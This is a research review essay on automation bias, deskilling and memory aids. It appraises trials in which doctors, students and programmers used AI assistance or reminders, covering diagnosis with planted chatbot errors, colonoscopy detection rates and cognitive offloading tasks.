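Unlike most people solving puzzles of this kind, doctors making a diagnosis have years of training in the task. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all registered doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

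Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. One group saw the unaltered recommendations, while the other saw a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

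Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about twice as large, around 28 points.

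The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors who saw errors did worse than they would have done alone. Part of the gap may have arisen because correct advice helped the other doctors. The trial also had no untrained doctors. Training may have made the participants more careful, but it did not fully protect them from the AI's errors.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set it to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally never. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Half of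 them first classified each sound on their own, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly. Once the AI was right 60% of the time or less, participants were less accurate with its advice than without it.

All the advice on the last ten recordings was wrong, so participants' 58% accuracy means they still followed about 42% of it. When asked afterwards what they had noticed, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. The AI's advice was simply "normal" or "abnormal", so people evidently follow wrong advice even when it isn't presented in fluent prose.

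Radiologists also followed wrong advice in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

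*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks with some independence. They were confident in the work but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a fault. Telling them to check more would probably have helped little unless it changed what they checked.

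People can also miss an AI's error without adopting it, in which case the miss matters less. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors overall, 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% where it was right.

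### How realistic are planted errors?

In most of these studies, the researchers planted or simulated the errors, and the tasks had no consequences beyond the experiment. People may not behave this way in ordinary life.

Trick puzzles probably inflated the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, because the chatbot's wrong answers were so tempting. That does not explain the results with clinical cases or heart sounds, or why Jones and colleagues' students abandoned the answers they had been surest of.

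Still, the rate at which people follow wrong advice varies too widely for a figure from one task to represent how people treat AI advice in general. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tested advice from an AI decision aid, members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice.

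The objection that the stakes in these trials were low is harder to dismiss. An incentive of twenty cents a puzzle made people more careful. The doctors were diagnosing fictitious patients or isolated recordings, and a doctor with a real patient has a much stronger reason to be careful than twenty cents. But real clinics also add fatigue and interruptions, which would make it harder to check the AI's advice.

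There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance from those of physicians who did not. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. But if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, the notes would look alike even if they had copied it. The comparison also does not show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

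Real errors may also differ from planted ones, because a researcher can plant an error in a question that people find easy, while a good model tends to make mistakes on questions that people also find hard. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with human raters on questions ranging from specialist knowledge to detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9%, and questions like these are the main ones where following the AI would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

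Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct. Where the suggestions were wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. There was therefore no sign that the model's errors harmed performance, but accuracy had little room to fall, since people answered only 28.4% of these questions correctly without help. Seeing two answers may also encourage people to compare them, which a single confident answer does not.

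In a classroom exercise reported in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot with no planted errors. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently could not tell good influence from bad. The exercise covered one case and had no comparison group, and some of the 26 may have changed a correct ranking for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Even so, it suggests that a working chatbot misleads some people while helping more of them.

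### Whether rare errors are harder to catch

The planted error rates are the least realistic feature of these trials. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, as was the one in the trial of Pakistani doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial in which warning cues raised doctors' scores, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 but still planted errors in three of six cases. Current models are wrong far less often than that on questions of ordinary difficulty.

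This could mean the trials understate how readily people follow any particular error. Someone who sees a mistake in every second answer has more chances to become suspicious than someone who sees one in fifty. Matzen and colleagues tested this in their letter-search task by varying the simulated AI's accuracy from 50% to 95%. People became less likely to notice its errors when its accuracy was very high.

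*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rarer. In one of its studies, where 10% of items were targets, people missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's judgements did not reduce the misses in that study, presumably because a majority vote doesn't help when most people miss the target. The participants were looking for rare items rather than rare AI mistakes, but the tasks are similar, and the NTSB cited a similar result for road hazards.

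The best evidence on chatbots comes from the students in Jones and colleagues' study who received feedback. Among those whose chatbot had been right four times, 67% accepted its first error, even though it contradicted the answer they had been surest of. In an earlier experiment, the false answer came on a question the students felt unsure about, and 96% of those with the same good experience accepted it, though that group had only 24 people. Four correct answers are a short record compared with months of daily use, but if four are enough to make people this trusting, months of good answers are unlikely to make them more suspicious.

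Rarer errors still do less damage in total. If an AI gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the user rejects a fifth of those, the user accepts 40 wrong answers. If it gets two wrong and the user rejects neither, the user accepts two. A hospital that switches from the first system to the second makes its patients much safer on average, but when the second system is wrong about a patient, the doctor is less likely to notice.

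## The case that reliance erodes unaided skill

A doctor who overlooks an AI's rare mistake may still have the skill to catch it on a better day. Some critics of AI assistance also worry that after working with the AI for long enough, the doctor will lose that skill.

The argument that reliance erodes unaided skill is largely the one Bainbridge made about control rooms. When a tool does a task, its user gets less practice and becomes less able to do the task alone. The user also becomes less able to check the tool, because judging a diagnosis or a piece of code takes much the same knowledge as producing one. Someone who can't judge the tool's output has little choice but to accept it, and so practises even less.

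The safest part of the argument is the claim that people who hand their practice to an AI will learn less. Psychologists have studied how people acquire skills for over a century, and Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider this claim almost certain in *Is AI making us stupid?*. The other steps are less secure. Using an AI need not remove practice, since people can ask it for an explanation and then do the work themselves. There is also little direct evidence that people who lose skill by using an AI then miss more of its errors.

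"Erosion" can also mean different things. A student who copies a chatbot's answers may never learn to add fractions. An accountant who learned at school may forget how. Someone else may remember how but give up on a page of fractions because it feels tedious after an hour with a chatbot. All three would do badly on a test without the tool, so a low score does not show whether a person failed to learn, lost a skill or lost the motivation to use it.

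### Learning less

Students seem to spend less time practising now that chatbots are available. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme published by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working on an interactive graph. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on the word problems fell by 26.9%. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders (about ten years old).

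The age pattern makes AI a likely cause. But time is an imperfect measure of practice, because a student who gets a clear explanation from a chatbot may finish sooner and learn just as much. Experiments that test students without the chatbot are better evidence of learning.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran such an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic the class had already covered, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

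The classes differed only in the help available during practice. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chat interface to GPT-4, similar to ChatGPT. The rest had a restricted tutor built on the same model, which was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. For the classes with either tool, the table shows the average score of the classes without one plus the tool's estimated effect.

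| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Restricted tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The 17% fall the paper reports for the ordinary chatbot is therefore about 5 points from an already low score. Students with the restricted tutor did about as well on the exam as students with no AI, so the laptops, which both AI groups had, can't have caused the harm. The tutor result is also a little disappointing, because students who more than doubled their practice scores might have been expected to learn more than students with no AI.

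Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse on the exam mainly because they used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", taking its answers without working through the problems. The chatbot could also have taught them wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" If it had, students should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the practice problems it most often got wrong. But its errors of logic, the more common kind, sharply lowered students' practice scores and had no significant effect on their scores on the matching exam problems.

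Students with the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those with the restricted tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. An earlier version of the paper had the blunter title *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, but the later title fits the results better.

Adults learning on the job can have the same difficulty. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, though most had been programming for at least four years. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

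The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks (the paper gives 17%). They were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI did not. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code), probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them. The debugging result also bears most directly on checking, since a programmer needs that skill to find the faults in an AI's code. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the finding is unlikely to serve his employer's interests.

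Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and grouped those with AI by how they had used it. Four people who had the assistant write the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then asked it how the code worked, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked better questions may have been more curious or capable programmers who would have scored higher anyway.

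Not every experiment finds that students learn less with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. They then tested the students without AI, immediately afterwards and again a week later. Students who had used AI scored higher on the immediate test and kept a smaller advantage after a week. The advantage lasted for those who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

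A likely explanation is that AI harms the learning of whatever part of the work it takes over. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and they were tested on the topic. In the Turkish school, by contrast, the chatbot did the calculations that students later had to do themselves in the exam. Cash and colleagues describe another experiment that fits this explanation, in which Melumad and Yun (2025) had people learn about a topic from either a Google search or an AI and then write advice for a friend. The AI users wrote shorter and less helpful advice. The AI had done the reading and summarising for them, which is how the others had learned about the topic.

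There is good evidence that people often learn less when an AI does the exercise for them, but it covers short periods. The Turkish students took each exam in the same session as the practice, and the programmers took their quiz immediately after the tasks. A difference that appears within an hour could grow over a school year or disappear once students revise for an important exam.

### Giving up sooner

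In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure motivation as well as performance. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments and analysed the results of 1,060.

In two of the experiments, people worked through fraction problems that grew from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a person could get the correct answer by typing "answer?". After 12 problems (11 in the second experiment), the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test, with five questions before the AI disappeared and three after.

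Everyone received the same pay however well they did. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and people could skip any problem by clicking a button. The researchers therefore treated skipping as giving up, not as a sign that the person could not solve the problem. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
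|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions (307 people) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with GPT-5 could pass that test without knowing any fractions. Together with a check for inattention, the rule removed 25% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. The AI group therefore kept more of its weakest members, who did badly once the AI was gone. If everyone the researchers dropped would have scored zero on the last three problems, putting them back would leave both groups at about 55%, with no gap. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the flaw could account for the whole result.

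Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to fix this problem. Everyone first solved three easy problems without AI, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% of those with AI and 12.9% of those without. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar showing solutions to the three easy problems, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant.

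The gap in skipping was only 3 points, which could easily be chance, so the largest and most careful of the fraction experiments does not show that AI made people give up. The reading experiment provides better evidence that it did. People who had used AI skipped roughly 20 questions in total, compared with two or three for the others. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

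Adults don't lose their ability to read while answering five questions, so if people in the reading experiment did worse after using AI, they were probably making less effort or had not got used to the task. Practice may matter more with fractions, because many adults are rusty and the group without AI had just solved 11 problems, seeing the correct solution after each mistake.

Losing the AI may also have irritated some people enough to make them skip problems, particularly as they would receive the same pay either way. The second sidebar was meant to make the change on screen equal for both groups, but losing three solutions you have already seen is very different from losing an AI that answers everything.

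At the end of the second experiment, people with AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Because participants chose how to use the AI, these results don't establish that asking for hints protects people. Those who wanted only answers may have been less interested in the task from the beginning.

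The remaining 12% show how much this can matter. They had access to the AI but said they had not used it, so they worked without help, like the comparison group. Yet they solved 89% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the comparison group. The AI can hardly explain the difference if they never used it. More likely, people who choose not to use the AI are unusually good at fractions or unusually determined. The groups had not differed significantly on the three easy problems at the start, so those problems evidently did not measure everything that mattered.

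Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test either. The researchers warn that the effects could accumulate over months or years of daily use, but the effects could also fade within minutes as people get used to working alone again. Three problems are too few to show which is more likely.

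### Losing a skill already learned

A study of experienced doctors better tests whether people lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days.

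The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, so this one matters a lot to the debate.

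The study compares detection before and after AI was introduced, but other things changed too. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, two important factors. But they could not adjust for everything, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

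In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks such differences probably still affect the result. Zhou also points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If doctors examined patients more quickly because clinics were busier, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

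The results with AI are another reason for caution. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. So either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up the loss, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find.

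Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it may also have lost skill by using it at other times. This is possible, but supporting it would require data on how much those doctors had used AI.

If the fall is real, it may reflect complacency more than lost skill. The researchers doubt that an unrelated trend explains the result, because doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months. For the same reason, it is hard to believe that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers themselves suggest that doctors who are used to AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues (2022), in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was helping them look for growths. Perhaps the doctors got used to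 searching less thoroughly and kept doing so on days without AI. A doctor might correct that habit much faster than they could relearn a forgotten skill.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably. They call it "skill reallocation", meaning doctors practise spotting growths less and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. The study did not measure those other things. Even if doctors improved at them, a patient examined without AI would still be worse off if the doctor missed an adenoma. In their published reply, the Polish study's researchers say they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

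A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Patients with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
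|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI than before. Neither group's performance after using the AI differed significantly from before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

There are several ways to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The loss may also be limited to small growths, which the Norwegian trial did not count. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per patient as before. Finally, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have relied little on the AI, since they did no better with it.

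The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling either. The less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve between the first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average. If AI held back that improvement, the figures before and after could look the same. To check, the researchers would have needed to compare them with similar doctors who worked without AI throughout.

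Other studies from the same field are mildly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues (2026) followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI, and detection without it did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, though doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but they compared only six doctors.

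Skills decay without practice, but three months or even three years may be too short to see it in someone who has practised for decades. In colonoscopy, doctors using AI also still do most of the work. A programmer who stops writing code altogether, or a translator who only corrects a machine's drafts, gives up far more practice. So far, the evidence that AI has made skilled people worse at their jobs comes mainly from one disputed study.

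### Skills and basic capacities

People could lose particular skills by relying on AI without their minds weakening in general. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, which people learn for particular tasks, from basic cognitive abilities, which they use in almost everything. Arithmetic and flying an aeroplane are skills. Selective attention and working memory (the ability to keep things in mind while doing something else) are basic abilities. They expect people who hand tasks over to AI entirely to lose the skills involved, or never acquire them, but think basic abilities may hold up better.

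Their main argument comes from research on cognitive training. People who practise a memory or attention exercise get better at that exercise but barely improve at other tasks. Where training does have a wider effect, people mostly seem to use their existing capacity better rather than gain more. If months of deliberate exercise hardly increase working memory, no longer memorising appointments probably won't reduce it much.

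This is sensible but indirect, because something can be hard to increase and still be easy to damage. For example, a poor diet can stunt a child's growth, even though no exercise makes an adult taller. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is associated with modest improvements in basic abilities, so these abilities are not completely fixed. A child who has an AI do years of schoolwork might miss some of that improvement. Cash and colleagues list the effects of long-term use and childhood use as open questions.

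In *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) review more than 500 studies. They suggest that earlier technologies mostly disrupted how people allocate their mental resources, while generative AI may erode higher abilities, including people's capacity to monitor their own thinking. They present this as a hypothesis based on early findings. Their review was designed to collect risks and negative associations, so it can't show how these compare with the benefits.

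Willingness to think is neither a skill like arithmetic nor a capacity like working memory, but it may be what changed when Liu and colleagues' participants skipped reading-comprehension questions they could probably have answered. Someone who loses it may do worse at many tasks even if their skills and memory remain intact. Cash and colleagues also list this as an open question.

The distinction between losing a skill and losing memory capacity is fairly good news for people whose working memory is already poor. A woman who loses track of a long benefits form might ask a chatbot what she has filled in and what comes next. She may not learn how the form works, and she may get worse at using the handwritten lists she relied on before, but there is little reason to think that using the chatbot will shrink her working memory. Whether she should mind losing the lists depends partly on whether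 she will ever have to manage without the chatbot.

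## The case that assistance makes up for limited attention and memory

Researchers test whether people have lost a skill by taking the tool away and seeing how they manage. That may be the wrong test for some people. A person who can't keep a plan in mind while doing something else may need a list or an alarm for life, as a short-sighted person needs glasses, and what matters to them is how well they manage with it.

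Defenders of assistance add that people with limited attention and memory have the most to gain from it. Reminders save someone with a good memory from only an occasional lapse, but they could save someone who forgets half of their plans from many more. If that is right, the people who rely most on an aid may also be the people it helps most.

The comparison with glasses holds only if the aid is accurate, the person has it when they need it, and going without it would not improve their own ability. A paper list in a pocket meets these conditions fairly well, but a chatbot used for advice may not meet any of them.

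### The extended mind

The best-known philosophical version of the argument is *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. More generally, they argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens partly outside.

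Clark and Chalmers do not extend this to every object a person uses. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily and automatically trusts what he reads there. The information is also there because he accepted it in the past, although they were unsure whether this last condition is necessary.

If they are right, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga with part of her memory missing. Many philosophers doubt that a notebook can be part of anyone's mind, but the practical argument does not depend on that claim. Even if the notebook is only something Otto owns, he uses it to reach the museum and might not get there otherwise.

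In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and outside tools, and that working with AI continues this practice. He also thinks people will need to get better at judging when to trust such tools. Otto trusts his notebook without making that judgment, much as the Royal Majesty's officers trusted their GPS display, and he is safer than they were mainly because he wrote the notes himself.

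### Reminders in the laboratory

To test the claim about who gains most, psychologists have used a delayed-intention task, in which people have to remember to do something later while busy with something else. In a version developed by Sam Gilbert of University College London and colleagues, a person drags numbered or lettered circles to the bottom of a square on a screen, in order. Some new circles appear in blue, orange or pink, then fade to yellow like the rest after two seconds. The first colour shows which of the other sides the circle must go to when its turn comes. By then the person has moved several other circles and may have seen more coloured ones.

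Without reminders, the person has to remember where each of these circles goes. With reminders, they can move a circle close to the correct side as soon as it appears and leave it there until its turn, much as someone might put a letter by the front door to remember to post it.

In *Individual differences in working memory capacity predict benefits to memory*, Ball, Peper and colleagues (2022) gave three versions of this task to 268 students. Each round had 17 circles, six of them coloured. In some rounds, each circle stayed locked in place until its turn, so students had to rely on memory. In others, students could not continue until they had moved each coloured circle. The students also took three tests of working memory capacity, in which they tried to remember letters or positions while doing sums or making simple judgements.

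Students moved about 57% of the coloured circles to the correct side from memory and about 95% with reminders. Those with higher working memory capacity did better from memory, but capacity made no significant difference when everyone had to use reminders.

This result strongly favours reminders, but as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, the reminders made the task so easy that scores had little room to differ. A harder task might have shown that people with high capacity also make better use of reminders. The researchers also excluded ten students who got less than 70% right with reminders, assuming they had not followed the instructions. That was probably true of most of them, but the rule would also have removed anyone for whom reminders did not work.

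People with low capacity gain more partly because they start lower. If everyone reaches 95% with an aid, someone who starts at 40% gains 55 points and someone who starts at 75% gains 20. Any aid that brings everyone close to the maximum will help the weakest most, whether or not it suits their particular weakness. This hardly matters in practice if the aid gets nearly everyone to do the task, such as taking a pill after dinner.

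### When reminders did not close the gap

Two earlier studies had found that reminders helped everyone about equally. Morrison and Richmond (2020) had people memorise strings of up to ten letters, with or without the option of writing them down. Notes improved performance, but people with low working memory capacity gained no more than others. Scarampi and Gilbert compared younger and older adults on a version of the circle task. Older adults did worse when they had to remember three special circles without reminders. Reminders helped both groups by similar amounts, so the gap remained.

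In *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, Richmond, Burnett and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by giving 208 students both the circle task and the letter task under conditions as similar as possible. Students first worked from memory, then had to use the aid, then could choose between the two. They got feedback after each trial.

When students had to use the aid, it generally narrowed the gap between the third with the highest capacity and the third with the lowest. On the circle task, the low-capacity students gained more when they had three or more special circles to remember. On the letter task, they gained more with strings of up to six letters, but with eight letters the two groups gained about equally and the high-capacity students stayed ahead.

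The differences were also modest. Working memory capacity explained at most about 12% of the variation in how much the required aid helped across the 208 students. Richmond and colleagues had excluded 155 of the original 363 students, mostly for failing attention checks or admitting that they had cheated. The excluded students included 23 who had done worse with the required aid than without it. Leaving these 23 out makes the aids look more dependable than they were, though some of them surely weren't trying.

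The most likely explanation for Morrison and Richmond's result is that their participants could ignore the aid. They never had to try it, and they got no feedback on how much they were forgetting. Richmond and colleagues' students had tried the aid and received such feedback before they chose whether to use it. Even so, on the letter task the low-capacity students benefited less consistently from an optional aid than from a compulsory one.

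### Whether people use the help they need

The argument that aids make up for poor memory assumes that people with poor memories will use them, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the 2022 experiment by Ball and colleagues, students with low capacity chose reminders more often. Richmond and colleagues found no such relationship on either task, at any level of difficulty. They suggest that low-capacity students used the aid less than they should have. In Scarampi and Gilbert's study, older adults set reminders no more often than younger ones, although they needed them more. The older adults were also overconfident about how well they would do without reminders, which may explain why they didn't set more.

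There also doesn't seem to be a type of person who leans on aids for everything. In *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) tested 65 students on the circle task and on copying coloured patterns, where they could look back at the original as often as they liked. On both tasks, how much students offloaded was related to their short-term memory capacity. But students who offloaded a lot on one task were no more likely than the rest to offload a lot on the second. Someone who depends on a phone for appointments may therefore rely very little on a chatbot for writing.

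Students also used reminders when they would have done better without them. In some rounds of the 2022 experiment, students chose between relying on memory, which earned ten points per correct circle, and using reminders, which earned between two and eight. An average student, who remembered 57% of the circles, should have chosen reminders only when they earned about six points or more per circle, but students were willing to use them at about four and a half. They were underconfident on two of the three versions of the task, and they may also have preferred to avoid the effort. An earlier study by Sachdeva and Gilbert found that people chose reminders more sensibly when real money depended on the points.

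This excess is mild, since people lose a few points but save some effort. A person who doesn't set a reminder because they wrongly expect to remember their medication has a more serious problem. The laboratory gains are largest when people are required to use the aid, so they probably overstate the benefit of an app that people can ignore.

### Older people and patients

Most of these experiments tested students, whose memories are probably better than average. *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory* (Ball, Peper and Robison, 2024) compared students with people aged 55 to 77. Participants judged how many syllables each word had, and pressed the space bar whenever they saw one they had studied beforehand. In half the blocks, the studied words stayed at the top of the screen as reminders. An eye tracker recorded how often people looked at them.

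In the first experiment, with 96 people, the two age groups did equally well with or without reminders. Recognising a particular word such as "peach" takes little effort, and this kind of memory holds up well with age. In the second experiment, with 81 people, participants had to respond to any member of a category, such as any fruit. With four categories to remember and no reminders, the older adults did worse than the students, and they had been more overconfident beforehand. With reminders, the gap disappeared. The older adults looked at the reminders more often than the students, so they seem to have compensated once they noticed the difficulty.

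The results are more limited than the paper's title suggests. Older adults had a measurable disadvantage in only one of the eight combinations of task and condition, and each person had only four chances to respond per combination. The test of whether reminders gave older adults an extra benefit specifically when memory load was high fell short of statistical significance. The older volunteers also averaged about 16 years of education, so they may not represent older people in general, let alone people with dementia. Still, the pattern makes sense. Reminders closed the gap in the one combination where older adults were behind, and they were always in view, so nobody had to remember to set them.

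Evidence from daily life also suggests that reminders help, though it is less clear-cut. In *Remembering What to Do When the Time Comes*, Fellers, Miyatsu and Storm (2021) asked 128 people to contact the experimenter after two days. Those who set a reminder were more likely to do it, but people who set reminders may also be more conscientious. A 2021 meta-analysis by Tam and colleagues avoids that problem because it covered randomised trials. According to Fellers (2024), in *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks*, it included 12 trials of text messages reminding people with high blood pressure to take their medicine. Patients who got the messages had better blood pressure and reported taking their medicine more regularly.

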